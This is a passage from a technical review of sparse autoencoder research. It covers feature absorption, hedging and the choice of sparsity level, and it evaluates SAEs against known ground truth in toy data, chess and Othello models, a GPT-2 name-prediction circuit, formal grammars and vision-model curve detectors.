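The effect of crowding depends mainly on how many features are active at once. For features with random directions and equal strength, the typical interference on one measurement is about the square root of the ratio of active features to dimensions. It is 0.45 in the data of Korznikov and colleagues, 0.35 in Plascencia's basic version and 0.21 in SynthSAEBench. In the 2022 experiment, it would be below 0.2 even with ten active features. The early success therefore came from an easy case. Sharkey and colleagues suspected this and listed the small amount of superposition among their data's shortcomings.

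The total number of features matters less. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that the distance from a feature to its nearest neighbour depends strongly on the number of dimensions but only logarithmically on the number of features. They estimate that a billion features in a model with about 2,000 dimensions would overlap roughly as much as the 16,384 in their benchmark. The features of a language model could therefore overlap less than the 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, even if the model has a huge number of them. Nobody knows how many features are active at once in a language model, so its position on this scale is a guess.

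TopK recovered nearly every feature in the most crowded data, so crowding can't be the whole explanation. Its recovery rate fell from 99.9% to 43% solely because the features had unequal frequencies, as the number of features, dimensions and active features stayed the same. A latent can learn a feature only from inputs that contain it, and a feature active in three of every million inputs contributes almost nothing to the average loss.

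The meaning of a perfect score depends on the SAE's width. Korznikov and colleagues calculate their percentages over all true features, so each missing feature lowers them. In SynthSAEBench, three quarters of the features can't have their own latent, but a perfect MCC is still possible in principle because MCC averages only over matched pairs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin built a control oracle from the 4,096 most common true directions and their exact strengths, which scores 1 on both MCC and F1 by construction.

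But a narrow SAE can have a lower loss with slightly wrong directions than with the right ones, so training can lead away from this oracle. If a feature without a latent often occurs with one that has a latent, tilting the latent's direction towards the missing feature lowers the squared error. This effect is known as hedging.

### Is the linear model or the SAE at fault?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso test SAEs on a benchmark whose features are, by construction, directions that add up, and the SAEs still fail. They conclude that the bottleneck is the SAE architectures and their training, not the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models store features this way. They therefore argue against the common explanation that SAEs do poorly on language models because the hypothesis is wrong.

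The argument is sound for the benchmark itself, and later work has partly confirmed it. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin (2026) had Anthropic's AI model Claude try to raise the benchmark scores, with occasional hints. With the same data and width, F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97, about the level of the probes.

One change was a slightly better encoder. After choosing the latents, it subtracts their reconstruction from the activation, measures the remainder, adds 0.3 times that to the original measurements and chooses again. Claude adapted this from a 2010 method for fast sparse coding. A single correction worked best. With more than three, the SAE reconstructed better but tracked the true features less well, much like matching pursuit. Another researcher reported an F1 of 0.989 with a different method, which switches off any active latent that doesn't help the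 reconstruction. The earlier limit of 0.88 therefore came from the SAEs rather than the data.

The directions improved less, from an MCC of 0.78 to 0.84. To find the limit, Chanin trained only a decoder with 4,096 columns and supplied the true strengths of the features, so that every latent fired perfectly. The MCC was still only about 0.87. So more than half of the original gap between 0.78 and 1 comes from training a dictionary that is too narrow with a squared-error loss, and a better encoder can't remove it. This part of the gap results from the width Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose, and it would not arise in the same way for an SAE with a latent for every feature. They regard it as part of the problem that SAEs should solve, because they expect SAEs for language models to be too narrow as well.

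Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tried to separate errors caused by the dictionary from errors caused by the encoder. On other artificial data, they gave a search algorithm the true dictionary, and it recovered the active features almost perfectly at every size they tested, even for combinations that had not occurred in training. When they ran the same search with dictionaries learned by SAEs, it fell short of this because the learned directions were substantially wrong.

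They conclude that learning the dictionary is the bottleneck. The encoder may still be partly responsible, since a poor encoder during training can lead to a poor dictionary, which a better search afterwards can't fix. However, classical dictionary learning, which also searches for each input's code during training, gave better dictionaries only on small problems. It too failed when the number of features grew large, so replacing the encoder is not enough at that scale.

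The second half of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's conclusion, that the linear hypothesis is not the bottleneck, doesn't follow for language models. Their benchmark shows that SAEs can fail even if the hypothesis is true, but it doesn't test whether the hypothesis is true of language models. There, SAEs could have the same flaws and the hypothesis could also be false. They point out that the benchmark reproduces several patterns seen in language models, such as the advantage of probes over SAEs and the poor reconstruction of Matryoshka SAEs. This makes a common cause more likely, but different causes can produce the same pattern. They also acknowledge that they don't know which levels of correlation, hierarchy and superposition would be realistic, and that some concepts may not be linear directions.

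If the benchmark reproduces the problems SAEs have on language models, improvements on it should carry over to them. So far the evidence is inconclusive. Chanin found that the new encoder seemed to break on language models at the setting that had worked best on the benchmark. With smaller corrections, any benefit was hard to distinguish from noise. He suspected that some of the gains came from fitting the SAE too closely to one artificial model, and planned to test it on models with different properties.

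## Features that nest or occur together

In the tests on artificial data, SAEs often learned wrong directions even though the data were sparse sums. Some of these errors come from training for sparsity, which rewards dictionaries that need few active latents. When features often occur together, one latent for the combination means fewer active latents than a separate one for each feature.

### Compounds instead of parts

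Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested this with two colours and two shapes. Each input combined one colour with one shape, such as "red triangle". They trained a tiny network to compress the four features into two dimensions and restore them. The network put the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. Red might lie at (1, 0), blue at (−1, 0), triangle at (0, 1) and square at (0, −1). They then trained SAEs on the compressed activations.

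Two different dictionaries of four latents can reconstruct these activations exactly. One contains the four parts, and the other contains the four compounds, which point along the diagonals. If every strength is 1, they compare as follows:

| Input | Latents on (parts) | L1 norm (parts) | Latents on (compounds) | L1 norm (compounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Red alone | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |

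Every input was a pair, so compounds gave a lower loss than their parts, and the SAEs mostly learned compounds. In the first experiment, only one of five training runs found even a single part. Varying the learning rate and the penalty a hundredfold didn't reliably help.

The two strengths in a pair were always equal in that experiment, so the activations lay on four rays. Anders and colleagues concede that compounds are probably the more natural description of such data. But when the strengths varied independently and the activations filled the plane, the SAEs learned the compounds even more cleanly. The L1 penalty is still slightly lower for compounds in that case. If each strength is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the L1 norm averages 0.94 for compounds and 1 for parts.

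When 75% of the inputs contained a single feature, the SAEs found the parts more often, but not reliably. If the network still stored the features on two axes, the penalty can't explain these failures, because at equal strengths the norm would average less for parts (1.25) than for compounds (1.41). In that case, training more likely got stuck in a worse solution.

Anders and colleagues also tried penalizing latents with similar directions. This didn't help, because the four compounds form the same cross as the four parts, rotated by 45 degrees. The researchers expect larger sets of features to be easier, because each compound is then much rarer than its parts. For example, ten colours and ten shapes are only 20 parts but make 100 compounds.

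### Absorption

A related error affects features that nest. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, generated data from four perpendicular features of strength 1. One was on for 25% of inputs and the others for 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an L1 SAE with four latents recovered all of them. The researchers then let one of the rarer features (the child) occur only together with the common one (the parent), just as the word "short" always comes with the property "starts with S". The SAE changed in two ways:

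- The parent's latent kept the right direction but stayed off whenever the child was on.
- The child's latent fired at the right times, but its direction became the sum of the parent's and the child's.

An input with both features now needs one latent instead of two, which lowers the average L1 norm for the two features from 0.30 to 0.27. The reconstruction is still exact, so even a tiny L1 penalty favours this dictionary. The error is called absorption because the child's latent has absorbed the parent feature. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *C2R* that TopK also favours absorption, because it frees one of the k latents for something else.

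Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using a concept with known labels, the first letter of a word. Their prompts listed a few words with their first letters, then a final word whose first letter the model had to supply. They mainly studied Google's small model Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents from the public collection Gemma Scope. For each letter, they trained a probe on the model's activations at the word and picked the latent whose encoder weights were most similar to the probe.

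In one SAE, latent 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S" and had an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most words starting with S but not on "short", where latent 1085 fired instead. Latent 1085's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

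Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than setting any other latent to zero. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 before setting it to zero, the effect almost disappeared, so the latent carried the information about the letter. Someone who had looked only at the words on which latent 6510 fired most strongly would have missed the gap.

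They count a word as a case of absorption if it meets three conditions:

1. The probe identifies its first letter correctly.
2. All the latents for that letter stay off.
3. One other latent, which points at least slightly along the probe's direction, affects the answer much more than the rest.

The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and their own SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) later reported a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 40.

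The measure probably undercounts, because it ignores words where the letter's latent fires weakly or where several latents share the letter's direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for a different error, in which one shared latent replaces all the children. In their model, each child's direction is a shared part of length 1 plus a part of its own of length α. If k children are on and each active latent costs λ, separate latents cost kλ and reconstruct exactly. A single shared latent costs only λ, but leaves an error of α²k. The shared latent is cheaper if

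λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With three active children and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. This error therefore occurs only when the penalty is strong enough, whereas the one Chanin and colleagues found occurs with hardly any penalty. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the threshold in 30 artificial settings by comparing the losses directly, but this mostly checks the algebra. Trained TopK SAEs switched roughly where the formula predicts in 12 of 16 settings.

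### Hedging

Absorption requires separate latents for the parent and child features. An SAE with too few latents for this makes a different error, hedging, which also distorted the directions in SynthSAEBench. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, isolated hedging with two perpendicular features and a single latent. Feature f₁ was on for 25% of inputs and f₂ for 5%, always together with f₁. Ideally, the latent would point along f₁, with no component along f₂.

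Suppose the latent instead tilts from f₁ towards f₂ by an angle θ. Leaving out the offset and the penalty, the squared error is sin²θ for the 20% of inputs with f₁ alone and 1 − sin 2θ for the 5% with both. The average error is

0.2 sin²θ + 0.05(1 − sin 2θ)

This is 0.05 when the latent points exactly along f₁. It reaches its minimum of 0.038 at a tilt of about 13 degrees, where the latent contains 0.24 times as much of f₂ as of f₁. In the SAE the researchers trained, the ratio was about a quarter. The tilted latent still has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with f₁, so the error is easy to overlook.

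A stronger L1 penalty didn't fix this, because the tilt doesn't make the latent fire on more inputs. If f₂ sometimes occurred without f₁ but was more likely when f₁ was on, a strong enough penalty did restore the right direction. If the two features tended not to occur together, the latent picked up a negative component of f₂, which the penalty didn't remove. Adding a second latent solved the problem for features that were merely correlated, but for nested features it replaced hedging with absorption.

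To measure hedging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked how far the old decoder columns moved along the directions of the new latents. If an old latent contains part of a feature that now has its own latent, it should lose that part. They compared the result with a copy trained on the same data without the new latents, and subtracted the movement expected along random directions.

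On Gemma-2-2B, this measure was much higher for SAEs with at most 4,096 latents than for wider ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536 latents. In one case, a single new latent fired on links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that mostly appears in such links.

Hedging therefore shrinks as an SAE gets wider, but absorption grows, so no width avoids all errors. Bussmann and colleagues say that wider SAEs also split features more and learn more compounds, since they have more room for specialized latents.

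### Too few or too many active latents

Even a wide enough SAE can mix features if too few of its latents may fire at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives an example with two perpendicular features of strength 1. The first is on alone for 40% of inputs, both are on for another 40%, and neither is on for the rest. The SAE has two latents but may use only one at a time. If its latents match the true features, it misses one feature whenever both are on, so the average error is 0.4. Changing the first latent to a 60/40 mixture of the two features lowers the error to 0.15. Using one latent for the first feature and one for the sum of both lowers it to zero. Absorption produces the same dictionary, but here the limit on active latents means that this dictionary also reconstructs the inputs better than the true features do.

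They then trained BatchTopK SAEs on five features, with an average of two active at a time. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. With an L0 of 2, the SAE learned every feature correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, it moved away from the true directions even though it was initialized at them, and the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component along the first feature's direction. When the correlations were negative, this component was negative.

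A larger test had 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 active at a time. At an L0 of 5, all the trained SAE's latents were mixtures of features, and its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the true directions and the same L0. At an L0 of 18, some of the trained SAE's latents were mixtures, but many were correct.

Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0. At a low L0, such a plot would show higher error for the true dictionary than for a wrong one.

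Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved, for a simplified SAE without an offset, that the true directions are not even a local minimum of the error if some inputs have more active features than the SAE is allowed to use. Their proof implies that uncorrelated features should mix too, but they didn't in the experiments. This may be because the trained SAEs had an offset, which can represent the average contribution of the missing features.

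In artificial data, the right L0 is the average number of active features, but for a language model this number is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest training SAEs with several values of L0 and comparing the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder columns. When many latents contain some of the same feature, their decoder columns become more alike. In the artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the true L0.

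For Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the average rose steeply when L0 fell below about 200. Probes limited to a few latents also worked best at an L0 of about 200. Most public SAEs they checked have an L0 below 100, so they conclude these SAEs are too sparse.

That conclusion is less certain than the result on artificial data. For Gemma-2-2B, the curve is nearly flat over a wide range, so one can use it to rule out values that are far too low but not to find the best one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suspect that a single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. In the first-letter experiments, Gemma Scope's latents had the highest F1 at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, which suggests that the best value depends on the feature.

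Starting training with too high an L0 seems safer than starting with one that is too low. In the data with 11 active features, SAEs that began with an L0 of 20 and ended at 11 learned the right directions. Those that began at 2 still had many wrong directions after training. JumpReLU SAEs settled near the true L0 over a wide range of penalties. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wrote a procedure that adjusts L0 automatically during training, but it needs a lot of tuning on language models.

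### Matryoshka training

Bussmann and colleagues proposed Matryoshka SAEs to prevent absorption in wide SAEs. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the first group of latents and the latent for "short" is in a later one. The first group has to reconstruct the activation for "short" without the later latent. Its error would rise if the "starts with S" latent stayed off, so training keeps that latent on.

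On artificial data with nested features, an ordinary SAE showed absorption, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the true directions with little overlap. For Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents in five nested groups, the smallest with 2,048. At an L0 of 40, they compared as follows with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
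| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

Training the Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer. As width increased from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, they improved or held steady on almost all measures, while other designs often got worse.

The table doesn't show the increase in hedging. The first group is in effect a narrow SAE, so its latents mix in features that only later groups can represent separately. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso noticed that hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder while absorption subtracts some, so they gave the smaller groups less weight in the loss to balance the two errors. In an artificial example with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 for the inner group made the errors nearly cancel.

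On Gemma-2-2B, giving each group's loss 0.75 times the weight of the next larger group's produced better results on several measures than either an ordinary or a standard Matryoshka SAE. Larger weights did better on one test of how well an SAE isolates unwanted associations, but the researchers couldn't explain why. They also showed that a single weight can't always balance the errors for every feature.

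### Other remedies

Jin and colleagues keep an ordinary dictionary and add a penalty computed over a batch of inputs. For each latent, they take the square root of the sum of its squared values, then add the results across latents. Consider five inputs, four with only a parent feature and one with both parent and child, all at strength 1. With the true directions, the two latents contribute √5 and 1, for a total of 3.24. With absorption, they contribute 2 and √2, for a total of 3.41. The new penalty is therefore lower for the true directions, whereas the total L1 norm is lower for absorption (5.41, compared with 6 for the true directions).

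The penalty applies only to latents with similar directions, to avoid merging unrelated features. It can still favour absorption if the parent seldom occurs without the child. With one input containing only the parent and four containing both, the sums are 4.24 for the true directions and 3.83 for absorption. Jin and colleagues proved a guarantee that requires a condition of this kind, which held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked in SAEs with 65,536 latents. They report less absorption and splitting with no loss in reconstruction.

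*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) changes the training text instead, disrupting the patterns in which words occur together. This consistently reduced absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Other designs build the hierarchy into the SAE itself. Plascencia describes one that learns the links between parent and child features along with the features themselves.

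Matching pursuit suits hierarchies for a different reason. Once it has picked the parent and subtracted its contribution, the remainder is perpendicular to the parent, so the next latent only has to represent what the child adds. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, tested this on a tree of 20 features, with 11 top-level features, three of which had three children each. L1 and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. A Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children apart but gave siblings directions that pointed partly away from each other, unlike the true ones. Only matching pursuit recovered both the parent-child and sibling relations, as long as the siblings' true directions didn't overlap too much.

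But matching pursuit doesn't rule out absorption. If the dictionary already has a latent for the sum of parent and child, the search picks it first and finishes in one step. Costa and colleagues warn that the method may work poorly where features don't form a hierarchy, and that choosing the best direction at each step can miss the best combination. Their tree was very small, and matching pursuit did poorly on the much larger trees of SynthSAEBench.

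## Networks whose internal variables are known

Artificial data come with a list of true features, but no network learned those features. For a few trained networks, people know independently what the activations should contain, from the rules of a game, an earlier study of the network's circuits, a grammar, or the responses of single neurons to simple pictures. This knowledge is a weaker standard than the list behind artificial data, because the network may not use the variables that people would use for the same task.

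### Chess and Othello

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 SAEs on each of two small language models, one for chess and one for Othello. In Othello, players place discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a row of discs changes colour when it is trapped between two of the opponent's discs. Both models received only lists of moves, not board positions. The Othello model learned from 20 million random legal games and the chess model from 16 million human games. The SAEs had 4,096 or 8,192 latents and took as input the 512-dimensional activations after the sixth layer.

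The answer key states which piece stands on which square. That makes 768 yes-or-no properties in chess (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 in Othello (the player's own disc or the opponent's). Karvonen and colleagues scored the SAEs in two ways:

- **Coverage** takes the latent that detects each property best, measures its F1 score, and averages over all properties.
- **Board reconstruction** uses 1,000 games to find latents that are right about some property at least 95% of the time they fire. In another 1,000 games, it predicts a property whenever any of its latents fires, and computes the F1 score of the resulting board.

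The best scores were:

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a randomly initialised network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The low scores for the random network show that the SAEs picked up something the trained network had learned. The gap between coverage and reconstruction shows that the latents contain most of the information about the board, but often not with one latent per square. Suppose ten latents each stand for a white knight on f3 together with a different second piece, and divide the knight's appearances equally among them. Each latent is always right when it fires but catches only a tenth of the cases, so its F1 is 0.18. Together they catch every case, so reconstruction is perfect. Karvonen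 and colleagues found many latents for configurations of this kind, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3.

This resembles the compounds of colours and shapes in artificial data, and it happens for a similar reason. An Othello position has about 34 discs on average, so about 34 of the 128 properties hold at once. SynthSAEBench also had 34 features on at a time, but out of 16,384. The Othello features are not sparse, and an SAE can use fewer active latents by merging squares. Crowding isn't the problem, because the features could all have perpendicular directions in 512 dimensions. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that dictionaries for another Othello model sometimes used nearly as many latents per input as the model had dimensions (128).

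The Othello coverage score of 0.52 is also better than it looks. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) points out that the evaluation code divides by 192 properties, although 64 of these concern blank squares and never count, so coverage can't exceed 128/192, or 0.667. If the 2024 score has the same ceiling, 0.52 corresponds to an average F1 of 0.78. The random network's score of 0.27 fits this explanation, because it is roughly what a latent with no information would get. For a property that holds in a share p of positions, a latent that is always on has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). With p at about 0.27, that is 0.42, or 0.28 after dividing by 192 instead of 128.

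Common properties cause the same difficulty in chess. Karvonen and colleagues also tested concepts that matter for strategy, and compared the best latent for each with a probe and with the best latent from a random network. Some of the F1 scores were:

| Concept | Probe | Best latent | Best latent, random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| An en passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
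| The player still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| The player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| The player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The latents for check and en passant are convincing, but the queen's score of 0.96 is not, because a latent that roughly tracks the length of the game does nearly as well. Similarly, an SAE trained after the chess model's first layer, where there is very little board information, had a reconstruction score of 0.52 when pieces on their starting squares counted and 0.01 when they didn't. Karvonen and colleagues therefore left those pieces out of the score.

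### How good the board is as an answer key

The positions of discs in Othello provide a reliable answer key for testing SAEs. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes probes that read each square with 99.4% accuracy. After the researchers removed a probe's directions from the activations and trained a new one, accuracy fell to 33%, which is chance for three options, so there was no second linear copy for an SAE to find instead. The network also uses these directions. When Baldwin (2024) changed activations along them in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, the model's moves were almost always legal on the edited board.

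Linear probes work when they classify a disc by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than by the more obvious variable of whether it is black or white. The chess model behaves the same way. One of its latents fired for a knight on e2 when Black was to move and on e7 when White was, which are the same square from the mover's point of view. Even in these networks, scoring latents against features defined by colour would have marked good latents as failures.

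The evidence is also specific to the model trained on random games. Cao and colleagues cite a study in which a version trained on championship games accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. Near-perfect probes therefore don't guarantee that a model treats identical boards the same way.

The ground truth is much less certain for strategy. The probe scores for forks and pins suggest that the chess model may not represent these concepts as directions, in which case missing them would not be a failure of the SAE. The list of concepts also came from the researchers' knowledge of chess. The SAEs learned latents for concepts that aren't on the list of squares, including one for a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board, and such a latent may well match something the network computes. High coverage is therefore stronger evidence that an SAE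 has found the network's features than low coverage is that it has missed them.

The board tests detect differences that the usual measures miss. SAEs with 8,192 latents did no better than those with 4,096 on L0 or on how well the game model made its predictions from the reconstructed activations, but they covered and reconstructed the board better. Cao and colleagues compared eight SAE types at an L0 of about 220, using Karvonen and colleagues' SAEs for five of them, and found board reconstruction scores from 0.46 to 0.94. Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as other types at low L0 and somewhat worse above 150. This may be because squares don't nest, so there is little absorption for Matryoshka training to prevent.

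*Playing Dumb* (2026) uses a similar answer key while training SAEs on the chess model Maia-2. It tracks how well the best latents detect 93 labelled concepts and keeps the version of the SAE with the highest total. This is a sensible way to choose an SAE, but the same concepts can no longer serve as an independent test of it.

### A circuit that picks the right name

Unlike board games, ordinary sentences don't have an exact state that can be computed. But for one narrow task, Wang and colleagues had already worked out much of the computation in the language model GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model continues with "Mary". They traced this to groups of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. Some heads detect which name occurs twice and where. Others use this information to exclude the repeated name and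 copy the remaining one.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, turned this account into an answer key with three attributes: the name to be predicted, the repeated name, and which of them comes first. They then built a dictionary with one vector for each value of each attribute. The vector for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation over prompts where that is true, minus the average over all prompts. If the activation averages 5 along some direction for Mary and 2 overall, her vector has a component of 3 there. The other attributes vary from prompt to prompt, so their effects mostly cancel in the average. A reconstruction is the overall average plus three vectors:

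activation ≈ average + u(answer) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

This supervised dictionary is a reference for what a sparse description of the task can achieve. Makelov and colleagues compared SAEs with it in three tests.

The first was approximation. They replaced the activations of a group of heads with the reconstruction and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right name to the repeated one. They also did the reverse, keeping only the average and the part the reconstruction missed. If the reconstruction contains everything relevant, the model should do as badly as with the average alone. L1 SAEs did well on both when trained only on prompts of this kind, but not when trained on general web text, as SAEs usually are.

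The second test was whether the dictionaries could be used to control the model's output. Changing the answer from Mary to Mike with the supervised dictionary required subtracting one vector and adding another. For the SAEs, a search could remove one latent and add one. An edit succeeded if the model's next word was the same as when it was given activations from a prompt that contained the new name.

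A successful edit alone could be misleading. An SAE with a separate latent for each combination of names and order would need only one latent per prompt, and swapping that latent would change the answer but also overwrite everything else. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

L1 SAEs were much worse at control than the supervised dictionary, even when trained on the task. TopK SAEs with three active latents nearly matched it, as did gated SAEs, which compute whether a latent is on separately from how strongly it fires. An SAE whose decoder directions stayed frozen at their random starting values did much worse, so training helped. Results were best when the search could pick any latents that suited the particular edit. Control was harder with latents chosen by how well they detected the relevant name, which is how a person would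 have to choose them.

The third test, which Makelov and colleagues call exploratory, was interpretability. They compared when each latent fired with many possible descriptions, including combinations such as "the answer is one of these names", and kept the description that fit best. Many latents reached an F1 score above 0.8, but choosing the best of many descriptions raises the scores.

This answer key is supported by causal evidence, unlike a list of chess concepts. Makelov and colleagues also tried other attributes, but none worked better, and one richer set approximated the same three. They stress, however, that several decompositions could work equally well for the network, so they did not require an SAE's directions to match the supervised ones. The results are therefore better evidence that some SAEs give control over the task than that they recovered its true variables. The best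 SAEs were also trained on sentences in which little besides these three attributes varied, which made the attributes much easier to find than they would be in general text.

### Brackets, arithmetic and simple sentences

Researchers can write down every rule of a formal grammar and still train a real network on the strings it generates. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) used three grammars: matched brackets of two types, arithmetic expressions with each operator written before its operands, and simple English sentences. They trained a two-layer transformer on each, and more than 99% of the strings these models generated were valid. They then trained SAEs on the activations after the first layer.

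The arithmetic grammar has a natural hidden variable, the number of expressions still needed to complete the string. This count starts at 1. An operator with n operands adds n − 1, and a digit subtracts 1, so a two-operand operator raises the count from 1 to 2 and a digit after it lowers the count back to 1. One latent fired almost exactly when the count was 1, with a correlation of 0.972. Other latents matched parts of speech, with correlations from 0.93 for conjunctions to 0.999 for adverbs, or fired when at least 11 brackets were open (0.92).

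Finding the count is more impressive because the network has to compute it. Each word in this grammar belongs to only one part of speech, so a latent can detect adverbs from the current word alone.

Success depended heavily on training details. Menon and colleagues replaced the activations with SAE reconstructions and checked whether the English model still produced valid sentences. It did so 92% of the time with TopK SAEs and 0.3% of the time with L1 SAEs, averaged over SAE sizes and sparsity levels. When they rescaled both the inputs and the reconstructions to a standard size, the TopK figure dropped to 0.4%.

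They then tested whether the latents had the effects their labels suggest by fixing one latent at a chosen value while the model generated text. Forcing the "one more expression" latent to its maximum should make the model stop after one more expression. In their examples, the model added exactly as many expressions as each string needed (one, two, four or eight), whatever the latent's value. Fixing the latent for adjectives also had essentially no effect on the sentences.

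So a latent can match a variable of the grammar almost perfectly without providing a way to control the network's computation. It is less clear why. The network may not use the count, the latent's direction may be slightly wrong, or the rest of the reconstruction may contain the same information. In Othello, edits along the probes' directions settled whether the network used the board, but there is no such evidence for these grammars. Menon and colleagues also acknowledge that each grammar has equivalent formulations with different variables, so the variables they chose describe the data exactly but may not be the ones the network uses.

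As a remedy, they added a term to the SAE's loss. During training, they mixed the latents of two similar tokens, and the term penalised the SAE if the model's output wasn't the same mixture of the two original outputs. The new SAEs had latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs with the predicted effects. For example, turning up the adjective latent produced more nouns, the only words that may follow an adjective in this grammar. It also made far more sentences ungrammatical.

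The extra term was also biased, because it rewards latents that affect the output almost linearly. Adjectives, verbs and adverbs are the parts of speech for which the current word alone determines what may follow. The new SAEs had no interpretable latents for brackets and arithmetic, where the network must look back through the string.

*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) suggests, from an experiment on formal languages, that the shape of the concepts matters too. Parts of speech formed clusters in the activations of a two-layer transformer. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs detected them imperfectly, and the best sparsity level differed from one part of speech to another. SpaDE is an SAE that measures how close an activation is to a learned point rather than how far it extends along a direction. Its best latents reached an F1 of 1. A cluster can be hard to separate from the others with a single threshold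 along a direction, even when it is easy to enclose by distance.

### Missing curve detectors

Researchers had no way to check whether the edges learned from photographs were true components. Checking is a little easier in a trained vision network, because people have studied some of its neurons closely. In InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, Cammarata and colleagues found a family of neurons that respond to curves, each preferring a different orientation. There were some orientations to which no neuron in the family responded strongly.

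In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained L1 SAEs on InceptionV1's early layers and tested the latents with the same artificial curves that Cammarata and colleagues had used on the neurons. Some latents closely matched known curve neurons. Others responded to orientations between those the known neurons detect, so the network had represented those curves in combinations of neurons that nobody had noticed.

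Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three latents, one for each curve and a third for both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error and trained two more SAEs with stronger L1 penalties. As the penalty rose, the double-curve latent weakened and the single-curve latents grew stronger. This fits Gorton's suspicion, but it also means that how the SAE splits the neuron depends on the penalty, which the network doesn't determine.

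Artificial curves reliably show what a latent responds to, but not how many curve features the network has. The known curve neurons can't show that either, because the point of the experiment was that they are incomplete. Gorton describes the work as a very early report built on examples. The curve SAE also covered only one of the layer's parallel branches, and later experiments showed that many features are spread across several branches.

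Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that the list of separate detectors was the wrong kind of answer key. Orientation is continuous, so a larger dictionary can always divide it more finely, as larger dictionaries did with edges in photographs. The team trained a dictionary of blocks, which are groups of directions that switch on together, instead of single latents. One block of 16 directions responded to curves of every orientation. As the orientation turned through a full circle, the block's output traced a closed loop. Three wave patterns, repeating once, twice and three times per turn, made up 89% of the output's variation.

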